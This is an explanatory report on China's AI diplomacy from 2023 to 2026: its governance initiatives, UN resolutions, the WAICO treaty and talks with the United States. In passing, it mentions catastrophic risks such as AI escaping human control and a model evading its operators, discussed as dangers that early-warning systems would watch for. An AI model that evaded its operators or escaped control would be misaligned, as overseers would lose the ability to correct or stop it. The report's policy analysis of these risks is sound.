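# China's AI diplomacy: courting developing countries while discussing safety and catastrophic risk with the West

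## What is China's AI diplomacy, and who conducts it?

China's AI diplomacy is the effort by Chinese officials, companies and scholars to influence how other countries obtain, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its two main audiences are developing countries and the West, and China addressed both within about two weeks in the autumn of 2023. On 18 October Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of the mostly developing countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. On 1 and 2 November a Chinese delegation attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries in a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems.

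The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, says every country has "equal rights to develop and use AI". It calls for developing countries to have more representation where governments make the rules, and for aid to close the gap in AI skills. These proposals are part of the development strand of China's AI diplomacy, which covers its dealings with developing countries over access, training, infrastructure and a voice in rule-making. Those countries, in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, form a loose political grouping called the Global South, to which China says it belongs.

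Bletchley belongs to the safety strand, meaning China's exchanges with Western governments and scientists about the serious risks of advanced AI.

The strands differ more in audience than in subject. In the October initiative, China also demands that AI "always remains under human control" and proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk. In the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry presented its proposals on development, security and governance together. The Bletchley signatories included Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity. Chinese delegates also promoted the October initiative at the British summit, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

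Chinese officials still endorse both UN governance of AI and dialogue with the United States. In September 2026, a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether an AI dialogue between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

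### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it similarly, as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so the ones that worried the delegates in 2023 are no longer at the frontier.

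Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from AI-aided weapons, major cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. Loss of control (失控, *shīkòng*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The declaration uses the milder phrase "issues of control". At the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai, Xi said that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his remark. The memo is by MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. MIRI picked its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo is useful for finding what Chinese leaders have said but unreliable for judging how typical those statements are.

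Two Chinese words are hard to translate because they have several meanings. *Ānquán* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Huang pointed out in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a column from the weeks around the Bletchley summit, that the official English version of the October initiative uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements used "safety". *Kěkòng* (可控), or "controllable", is an established term in Chinese AI policy. It can refer to human control over a machine, but also to political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. A Chinese official who calls for "safe and controllable" AI may therefore be worried about a runaway model, a hacked network or a chatbot that gives politically unwelcome answers, and readers have to work out which from the context.

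The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said in September 2026 that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese reports of the leaders' next meeting, in November, still used "artificial intelligence".

In the development strand, capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, data and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A ministry or start-up with suitable computers can run such a model without sending its data to the developer. Chinese officials usually say "open source", though strictly that term also covers the code and other materials needed to rebuild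 the system. Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, above all the US limits on advanced chips for China.

The talks can be official or unofficial. In official dialogue, representatives speak for their governments and can commit them. Unofficial or "Track 2" dialogue brings together scientists, scholars or former officials who do not negotiate for anyone. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of Track 2 dialogue as building relationships and solving problems, and gives the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Its examples of official contact are the government talks in Geneva in 2024 and an agreement later that year that AI should not control decisions on nuclear weapons.

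Unofficial participants can produce written agreements that bind nobody. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains joint recommendations to both governments from one such group of Americans and Chinese, covering AI, mobile networks and other digital issues.

### Who acts for China

The Party leadership sets policy and usually makes the big announcements. Xi launched the 2023 initiative. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". In Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a new international body (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). MIRI traces China's stated willingness to discuss AI governance with others to the national AI plan of 2017.

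The Foreign Ministry promotes the leaders' proposals abroad by publishing the official texts, answering questions about them at daily briefings and taking them to the United Nations. Five days after Xi's speech in 2023, China's UN ambassador forwarded the initiative to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity-building. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said in a speech in Paris that more than 140 countries had supported it (*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*).

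The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, takes part in AI diplomacy and also writes many of China's AI rules. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the agency published the 2023 initiative on the day Xi presented it to foreign governments in a speech. Two weeks later Gao Lin, who headed the agency's cybersecurity coordination bureau, suggested ways to use it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reported that Gao proposed using the initiative to guide the drafting of standards, building it into international exchanges, organising research on it and promoting it at major events.

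Two other bodies deal with the technology and the economy behind the diplomacy. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology, led the Bletchley delegation. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, guides industrial policy and the construction of computing infrastructure, on which any Chinese offer to other countries depends.

Much of the activity takes place in Shanghai, which hosts WAIC and is the seat of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that grew out of Li's 2025 proposal. The city's Xuhui district also houses an AI centre for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and later added South Africa and others. Basu dates the centre to January 2025 and expects China to use WAICO to expand a network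 of such centres, which already includes one for Laos.

Companies conduct much of the development diplomacy because they own the products. Basu notes that Huawei and other Chinese firms hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, often because their equipment is cheaper and quicker to install. He thinks this gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use the technology. Companies also take part in the safety diplomacy. Representatives of Alibaba and Tencent travelled to Bletchley with the officials, according to The Mainstream's *China's Vice Science and Technology Minister Attends UK AI Security Summit*. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' safety pledges, although the Chinese government did not join the governments' joint statement.

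Universities and research institutes provide most of the people for unofficial talks. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most important, followed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several of their best-known figures help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They include the policy scholar Xue Lan, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI ethicist Yi Zeng. These scholars do not speak for the government, but they have ties to it. Fu, for example, works from a Tsinghua centre, and her Paris speech included an account of the government's record.

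### Who talks to Washington

Vice-Premier He Lifeng, rather than any of the ministries that had handled Bletchley, led the AI talks with the United States in 2026. He is also "China's lead person for China-U.S. economic and trade affairs", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026).

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May to open a government dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records. When He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, they mainly discussed trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in one sentence at the end, but Bessent said the meeting focused on both trade and AI, according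 to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Geneva talks of 2024 took place outside that mechanism. He Lifeng's negotiators are also trade officials. His team for the talks with Bessent in South Korea to prepare the May summit included the vice-ministers of commerce and finance, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

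The arrangement makes someone senior enough to settle issues responsible for AI. It also means AI is discussed alongside tariffs and chips, so a dispute over either could delay the AI talks.

### Where China stands

China is one of the two leading AI powers. Its companies release the strongest open-weight models, though the best American models, which are closed, remain ahead. Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced AI" industry (The Sun Daily, *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*, 2026). As a US official, he has reasons to stress the gap, but few observers dispute that the US is ahead.

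Chips are China's weak point. US semiconductor controls began under Trump in 2020, and the Biden administration widened them four times, by Siddiqui and colleagues' count. In November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American maker Nvidia, and it needed a licence. Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that it was "probably many years behind". On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits again. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

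When Chinese diplomats demand equal access to AI for all, they are also objecting to restrictions on China's own access. In the 2023 initiative, China objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which Huang reads as aimed at the American chip controls. He thinks the initiative served both to oppose those controls and to win favour among developing countries.

China's claim to be a developing country makes this argument easier to make. Chinese state media used the claim even at Bletchley, when CGTN (2023) reported that China had come "as a developing country" to seek a governance framework with broad consensus. There is no agreed test for developing-country status. World Trade Organization members choose it for themselves, and in 2025 China kept the label there while promising not to seek new special treatment in negotiations. The claim has some support, since China's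 income per person is far below that of the United States and another country has withheld technology from it. But Siddiqui and colleagues credit the United States and China together with most of the world's progress in AI. China also deals with countries such as Kenya and Laos as a supplier, even if they call each other fellow developing countries at the UN.

### Timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
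- 18 October 2023: Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing.
- 1–2 November 2023: China joins the Bletchley Declaration in Britain.
- May 2024: Chinese and US officials hold AI talks in Geneva.
- 1 July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts China's resolution on AI capacity-building.
- November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons.
- July 2025: Li Qiang presents the Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes WAICO.
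- May 2026: Xi and Trump agree in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: The first countries sign WAICO's founding agreement.
- 20 September 2026: He Lifeng and Bessent discuss AI during trade talks in New York.
- 23–25 September 2026: On Xi's state visit, both sides agree on an AI dialogue and incident channel, per Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
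- 19 November 2026: Xi urges Trump to help keep AI under human control, per Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

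## What principles does China propose for governing AI?

China has set out its principles for AI in a series of non-binding documents since 2023. The main ones are the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, a white paper on global governance of June 2026 and Xi's speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Two government agencies added more detailed proposals the same day. Six ideas recur: respect for sovereignty, a leading role for the United Nations, AI as an international public good, open source, human control, and opposition to "overstretching" national security. Their wording has changed over the three years, in some cases in important ways.

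### The documents in order

The 2023 initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is short and consists almost entirely of principles. Besides equal access and human control, it covers privacy, discrimination, ethics reviews, misuse by terrorists and the military use of AI. China was still using it in November 2025, when it submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution to a discussion of innovation in the age of AI.

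The 2025 plan is more practical. In an unofficial English translation of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its thirteen points cover clean electricity, data centres, shared datasets, technical standards and AI's use of energy and water. Only the tenth is mainly about safety.

The white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), by China's State Council Information Office, covers the whole international order and gives AI only a few paragraphs. It explains the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2025 and which is separate from the similarly named 2023 AI initiative. Chatham House, a British think tank, noted in *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) that the paper appeared just as the G7 group of rich democracies published its own prescriptions for world affairs. It saw the paper as an attempt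 to balance global ambitions with financial restraint.

Xi organised his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), around four "observations" about openness and innovation, risk, protecting cultural diversity, and global governance. He also announced aid for developing countries and welcomed the founding of WAICO.

The agencies' documents are more technical. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026) is a ten-point initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little direct supervision. The agency wants agents from different countries and companies to be able to identify each other and work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) notes that the initiative is an invitation to cooperate, not an agreement.

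The National Development and Reform Commission's plan, which the business news outlet Yicai published in full as *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (Yicai, 2026), lists eight "actions" on subjects such as data, computing power and training. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes the plan as WAICO's to-do list, although the commission does not mention WAICO in it.

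### What the principles would require

The sovereignty principle of 2023 has two parts. Countries that supply AI must "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs. Under the first part, a Chinese or American company selling a chatbot in Kenya would have to obey Kenyan law. The second part is vaguer, because China does not define manipulation or interference. A government could invoke it against a covert influence campaign, but also against a foreign chatbot that gave an unflattering account of the country's leaders.

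China made sovereignty a separate principle gradually. In a 2022 position paper, as Huang recounts, it asked for regulation suited to "national conditions", and its UN ambassador repeated the point to the Security Council in July 2023. The October initiative gave sovereignty its own paragraph. The Cyberspace Administration now also asks countries to respect each other's governance models and "value choices" and to avoid "one-way export" (单向输出), which apparently means one country imposing its rules and values on the rest. An AI ethics plan from WAIC 2026 likewise leaves countries to act "in light of their national conditions", according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

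All this is in tension with China's wish for common rules. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, argues that governance cannot succeed if every country writes "an entirely separate rulebook". The agents initiative suggests one possible compromise, in which countries would share technical standards but keep their own data laws and political values. That could work for the protocols agents use to exchange messages, but it would work less well for dangerous models, because a model that one country regulates loosely can do damage in another.

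In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, Johanna Costigan doubts that Beijing would apply the principle where its own political interests are at stake. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model in traditional Chinese characters and its minority languages to depend less on Chinese data and models. The project fits what Xi said about the uniqueness of cultures, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. China does not accept that Taiwan is a country, so Chinese officials would presumably answer that the principle does not apply, which would leave Beijing to decide who counts as sovereign.

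China's preference for the UN follows from the same idea. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, while the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, exclude most countries. In 2023 China supported discussions within the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI. By 2025 it was backing two UN projects, a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance, and it called the UN the "main channel" for helping developing countries close the digital divide. None of these documents would give the UN power to inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model.

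Chinese officials use "international public good" broadly, for things that a major country provides for others. The white paper's conclusion, for example, describes the Global Governance Initiative as a "significant public good". Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that anyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish, such as street lighting. Advanced AI does not meet that definition, because it runs on scarce chips and its owner can cut off a customer.

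Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) presents the commission's plan as a way to carry out Xi's idea that AI should be an international public good. In the plan, this means sharing resources, including affordable computing services for developing countries, datasets in many languages and general-purpose models. But the commission only "encourages" and "promotes" most of these measures and sets no quantities or prices, so a company could keep its best model to itself without breaking any rule.

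Open source is the most concrete of the six ideas, because Chinese companies already release strong open-weight models. The 2023 initiative asked for AI technologies to be "available to the public under open-source terms". The 2025 plan added conditions, calling for security guidelines for open-source communities and free circulation of non-sensitive technical resources. In 2026 the commission repeated the call for security guidelines and offered to support countries that adapt open models to local needs.

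An open model makes it easier for a country to use AI without a foreign company's permission, which fits the sovereignty principle. But it also makes control harder, because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, however good the emergency response system. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, also writing for DigiChina, expects stricter pre-release testing in China for this reason. She thinks Beijing also wants to keep open source because it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

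China's practice has not always been open. When ChinaTalk published Huang's column in 2023, its editors remarked that the call for open source was awkward because the Cyberspace Administration had recently blocked Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. China also accepted more cautious wording when it negotiated with others. A week after Xi's speech, it hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for APEC, a group of Pacific economies that includes the United States. In their joint statement, the members of APEC (2026) encouraged support for open-source models with strong safeguards, subject to respect for security, data protection and intellectual property.

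China's fullest description of human control still dates from 2023, when it asked developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. China has not said who must be able to stop a system, how quickly, or what a developer should do if nobody can. Its 2026 documents mention "red lines" of security, ethics and human dignity without defining them. By contrast, the more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025 wanted the UN to set binding thresholds, as the analyst Xiaomeng Lu notes in the DigiChina forum.

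In the first point of its agents initiative, the Cyberspace Administration proposes to move groups of agents from "controllable interaction" (可控交互) to "autonomous collaboration" (自主协同). It announced this at the same conference where Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The two aims are compatible if people set the agents' goals and can interrupt them. The agency also asks for safety measures throughout an agent's life and for ways to identify agents, which would help investigators trace a harmful action. But many agents that coordinate among themselves are harder to supervise than one that waits for instructions, and the agency does not explain how people would supervise them.

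### Xi's second observation, clause by clause

Xi's speech devotes only five sentences to risk, in which he both responds to Western safety concerns and complains about American policy.

Xi said that governments should "strengthen risk-awareness" and make AI "secure and controllable". This is standard Chinese policy language, and both *ānquán* ("secure") and *kěkòng* ("controllable") are ambiguous. Earlier in the speech, Xi asked what happens to *ānquán* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version translates the word as "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, uses "safety" (Xi, 2026).

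Xi went on to call AI "a trusted tool for humanity". The word "tool" implies that people should stay in charge. But he had just asked his audience how humans should get along with "thinking machines", so he did not seem to regard AI as an ordinary tool.

"Inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) came next. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Secondary risks arise from its use and its effects on society. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, told DigiChina that the distinction may reflect concern about flaws in model design. This is one of the points where Xi came closest to Western safety researchers, many of whom worry about a model's own behaviour as well as its misuse by criminals.

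In the fourth sentence, Xi made practical proposals. He called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Western governments and researchers could agree with nearly all of this. An early-warning system would need someone to watch for signs of trouble, such as a model that helps with a cyberattack or evades its operators, and to alert others. An international system would require companies or governments to disclose information about their models that they now keep secret. Xi did not say whether he meant national systems or a shared one.

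He then called on governments to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". He didn't mention the United States or chips, but the white paper published a month earlier makes the target clearer. In it, the State Council Information Office accuses "some countries" of having "overstretched the concept of national security" to hold back other countries' economic and technological progress. It also mentions "small yards with high walls", a version of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for its technology controls.

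The argument behind the phrase starts from the widely accepted premise that a country may restrict trade to protect its security. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and a chip that trains a medical model can also train a military one. If a possible military use were enough to justify a ban, a government could ban almost anything on security grounds. China argues that the United States has done this, and that its real aim is to stay ahead.

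American officials would reply that military use of advanced AI is a real danger and that the same chips serve civilian and military purposes. The disagreement is therefore about which restrictions are justified, and China offers no test for telling a legitimate restriction from an overstretched one. China also imposes restrictions of its own. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that in 2026 the country's foreign-investment security reviewers blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The consultancy concluded that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive. Blocking one takeover is much narrower than restricting a whole country's access to chips, but the reasoning is similar. The 2025 plan's exception for "sensitive" resources also lets each government decide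 what not to share.

The words about "one country's security" come from a wider Chinese doctrine. In the white paper, China objects to countries that seek "absolute security" at others' expense. Applied to AI, this means a danger may justify domestic laws and joint monitoring, but not one country keeping the technology from another. Some Western proposals for reducing catastrophic risk depend on limiting who can obtain the most powerful chips. China could endorse the concern behind these proposals and still reject the limits on chips.

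### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | Initiative, Oct 2023 | Action plan, July 2025 | White paper, June 2026 (on AI, unless noted) | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | A separate principle | One of the guiding principles | "Sovereign equality" (for all governance) | Not mentioned; cultural diversity instead |
| The UN | Discuss a new institution there | "Main channel"; support for two UN projects | Central role | "Important role" |
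| Control | "Always" under human control | "Controllability" only | Human control of weapons | "Always" under human control; "loss of control" |
| Emergencies | Fast response according to risk level | Sharing of threat information; emergency response | Not mentioned | Early warning; emergency response |
| Restrictions by other countries | "Unilateral coercive measures" | Fewer "technical barriers" | "Overstretched" security (for all technology) | "Overstretching" security |
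| Military AI | Prudence, above all by major powers | Not mentioned | Human control; no arms race | Not mentioned |
| Privacy and bias | Both | Both | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The clearest addition to China's proposals concerns emergencies. The 2023 initiative called only in general terms for tests and "rapid and effective response". In 2025 China proposed that countries share information about threats and develop ways to respond to them. Xi added early warning in 2026, and the commission's plan from the same day calls for cooperation on cybersecurity threats and emergencies. The proposals have thus moved from preventing harm towards responding to it, though no document specifies which authority would contact which in an emergency.

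According to Arcesati, the Shanghai speech contained Xi's first known use of "loss of control" about AI in particular, although he had used the term in January about future technologies in general. His use of the term does not establish what he believes about the danger.

The Foreign Ministry's English summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), keeps the points on early warning and human control and the criticism of overstretched security. It omits the sentences on loss of control and a trusted tool, so a diplomat who read only the summary would have missed the part that most interested foreign safety researchers. The omission is weak evidence that the government was reluctant to publicize them, because summaries always cut something and it also published the full speech.

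China almost dropped its objection to American restrictions in 2025. Its action plan that year only asked countries to reduce technical barriers and did not mention monopolies or coercion. The criticism returned in 2026 in different terms. China objected to "unilateral coercive measures", meaning the American restrictions, and to "overstretching" national security, the American justification for them.

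Xi's speech leaves out privacy, bias and military AI, but China has not abandoned them. The commission's plan includes privacy and opposes racism and algorithmic discrimination, and the white paper from the month before includes military AI. A head of state's speech has room for only a few subjects, and Xi chose growth, risk, culture and cooperation. His milder phrase about the UN's "important role" may not signal a change in position either, since a Foreign Ministry spokesman again called the UN the main channel in September.

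Xi's most interesting omission is sovereignty. He said instead that AI should not erode "the diversity of world civilizations" or the uniqueness of national cultures. This makes a similar point in a way more attractive to foreign listeners, because people who distrust the word "sovereignty" may still dislike the idea that a few American companies' models could shape how their children write and think. It is also less exact, since "civilization", unlike "sovereignty", has no meaning in international law.

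### States, individuals and a say in the rules

The best argument for China's principles is that AI affects every country while very few have any influence over it. Most have no frontier developer to regulate. Many also don't belong to the groups where rich countries discuss AI, so they may have to live with rules they had no part in writing. In the white paper, China argues that rules gain wide recognition only if all countries take part as equals. This argument is practical as well as moral, since governments have little reason to enforce rules that others made for them.

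The head of a digital-economy academy in Singapore made a related argument in Xinhua's *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026). He said Southeast Asian countries want an open system that they can use and whose rules they can help write. He argued that global governance could create a new kind of inequality if it dealt only with risk and did nothing for countries without chips, data or regulators. He thought this would also be bad for safety, because countries that lack the capacity to govern AI cannot do much to make it safe. Xinhua chose to interview someone who praised China's efforts, but his argument does not depend on China's motives.

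It also applies to China, which has some of the world's strongest models and is therefore one of the few countries that already have influence. Equal participation would mean that Kenya or Laos could outvote it. Costigan still expects China's offer to appeal to leaders who fear being left out of the AI economy.

Critics object that the principles protect governments better than people. The "equal rights" in the 2023 initiative belong to countries. The initiative protects privacy and opposes discrimination, but it objects only to "illegal collection and use" of personal data, and a government that writes its own surveillance law can make the collection legal. The documents also give citizens no way to challenge a decision the state has made with AI. If other countries must respect each government's model, they also have less standing to complain on those citizens' behalf.

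China's record supports the objection. In 2021, it signed a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance. Huang points out that this pledge would have banned China's own practices. He also notes that China's AI regulations, which he considers perhaps the most ambitious in the world at the time, serve partly to control information at home.

China replies with a different account of human rights. In the white paper, it describes its approach as "protecting human rights through security, advancing human rights through development" and promoting them through cooperation. On this view, a farmer who gets a flood warning or a patient who gets a diagnosis gains something more real than a right on paper, and a technology ban that prevents such benefits harms people. China adds that it has joined 29 international human rights agreements and that its AI principles include privacy and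 fairness.

The reply is persuasive about access. Lack of computing power and skills does harm individuals, and Western governments that talk about rights while restricting technology must account for that harm. But the reply does not answer the objection about power. If a government's face-recognition system wrongly identifies someone, that person needs a court or regulator that can overrule the officials, which better access to AI does not provide. The principles allow a country that accepts China's case for an equal vote to write such protections into its own law, but they do not require it to.

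## How does China seek support at the UN and through its own AI organisation?

China's AI principles are not binding, so their influence depends on how many governments adopt them. At the United Nations, China seeks support by sponsoring resolutions and backing forums open to every country. It is also setting up WAICO in Shanghai, an AI organisation with its own treaty and members. Far more governments have supported China at the UN, where support requires little of them. More than 140 countries backed its 2024 resolution on AI, while WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026.

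### Two resolutions and a Group of Friends

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on civilian AI. The United States led the first, in March, and China co-sponsored it. China led the second, in July, with American support. Both passed by consensus, meaning that no government asked for a vote.

The American resolution is mainly about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in it the Assembly asked governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution is about capacity-building, and lists ways for countries to help each other, such as training, joint research and transfers of technology on terms both sides accept. Basu says it connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The two overlap a good deal, since the Assembly also asked for help for developing countries in the American resolution and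 for trustworthy AI in the Chinese one.

In the Chinese resolution, the Assembly also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which China can cite against American chip controls. The United States could accept the wording because it does not define discrimination, and because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The resolution does not require any country to share a model, pay for a data centre or lift an export restriction.

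The 140 supporters are therefore evidence that China chose a popular subject. Few governments would oppose helping poor countries learn to use AI, and a country could support the resolution without agreeing with China about sovereignty or security. China still gained, because it can now present capacity-building as an aim of the whole Assembly and it showed that it could draft a text on AI that Washington would accept.

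China then set up a more permanent coalition, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal club of countries that promote a shared cause. China and Zambia co-chair this one, which organises seminars and other events. Basu puts its membership at eighty countries and UN entities. Basu also credits the group with tabling the 2024 resolution, but the group first met on 3 December 2024, five months after the Assembly had adopted the resolution, according to the UN's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). The group more probably grew out of the coalition that had supported the resolution.

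### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

China supports the UN's two newest AI bodies, although they are not Chinese projects. In the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement of September 2024, the General Assembly decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, which set out how they would work. China had endorsed both a month earlier in its Global AI Governance Action Plan.

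The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but do not recommend policies. No country may have more than two members. China's are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business.

The agreement of 2024 did not last. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in the Assembly to appoint the panel, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

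China gained from this with little effort. Basu notes that the Trump administration has also cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy, and that at the start of 2026 it withdrew from two groups working on digital rights and cybersecurity training. He argues that Beijing now supports UN talks on AI partly because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation. The panel is weak evidence that it can. China's two members out of 40 cannot control the panel's findings. America's European allies voted the same way as China, so the vote shows that the United States was isolated but not that China was in charge.

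In the summary of its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It calls AI's potential benefits enormous, mentioning health research and the UN's development goals, and also assesses the risks. Covering both suits China, which has long wanted to discuss development and safety together. It also follows from the panel's instructions, which include opportunities as well as dangers.

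The Global Dialogue lets governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare their approaches. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can write binding rules, so China took little risk in supporting them. Both give every country a place in the discussion, which China has asked for since 2023. However, China also opened its own AI organisation for signature in July 2026.

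### From proposal to treaty

Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, but gave few details about how it would work. Xi promoted it to APEC leaders in South Korea that November. In June 2026 the government was still "stepping up preparations" and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No country had formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

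Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's AI organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the signatories included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, Indonesia's coordinating minister for the economy, and a deputy head of Russia's presidential staff. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China.

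The 29 signatories include China. The ministry's announcement is slightly ambiguous because it mentions Wang's signature separately from the list of foreign representatives. But Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that the signatories were Russia, China and 27 other countries. Reuters named six countries in Europe and Latin America and counted ten in Africa and twelve in Asia. That makes 28, which is consistent with China being the 29th.

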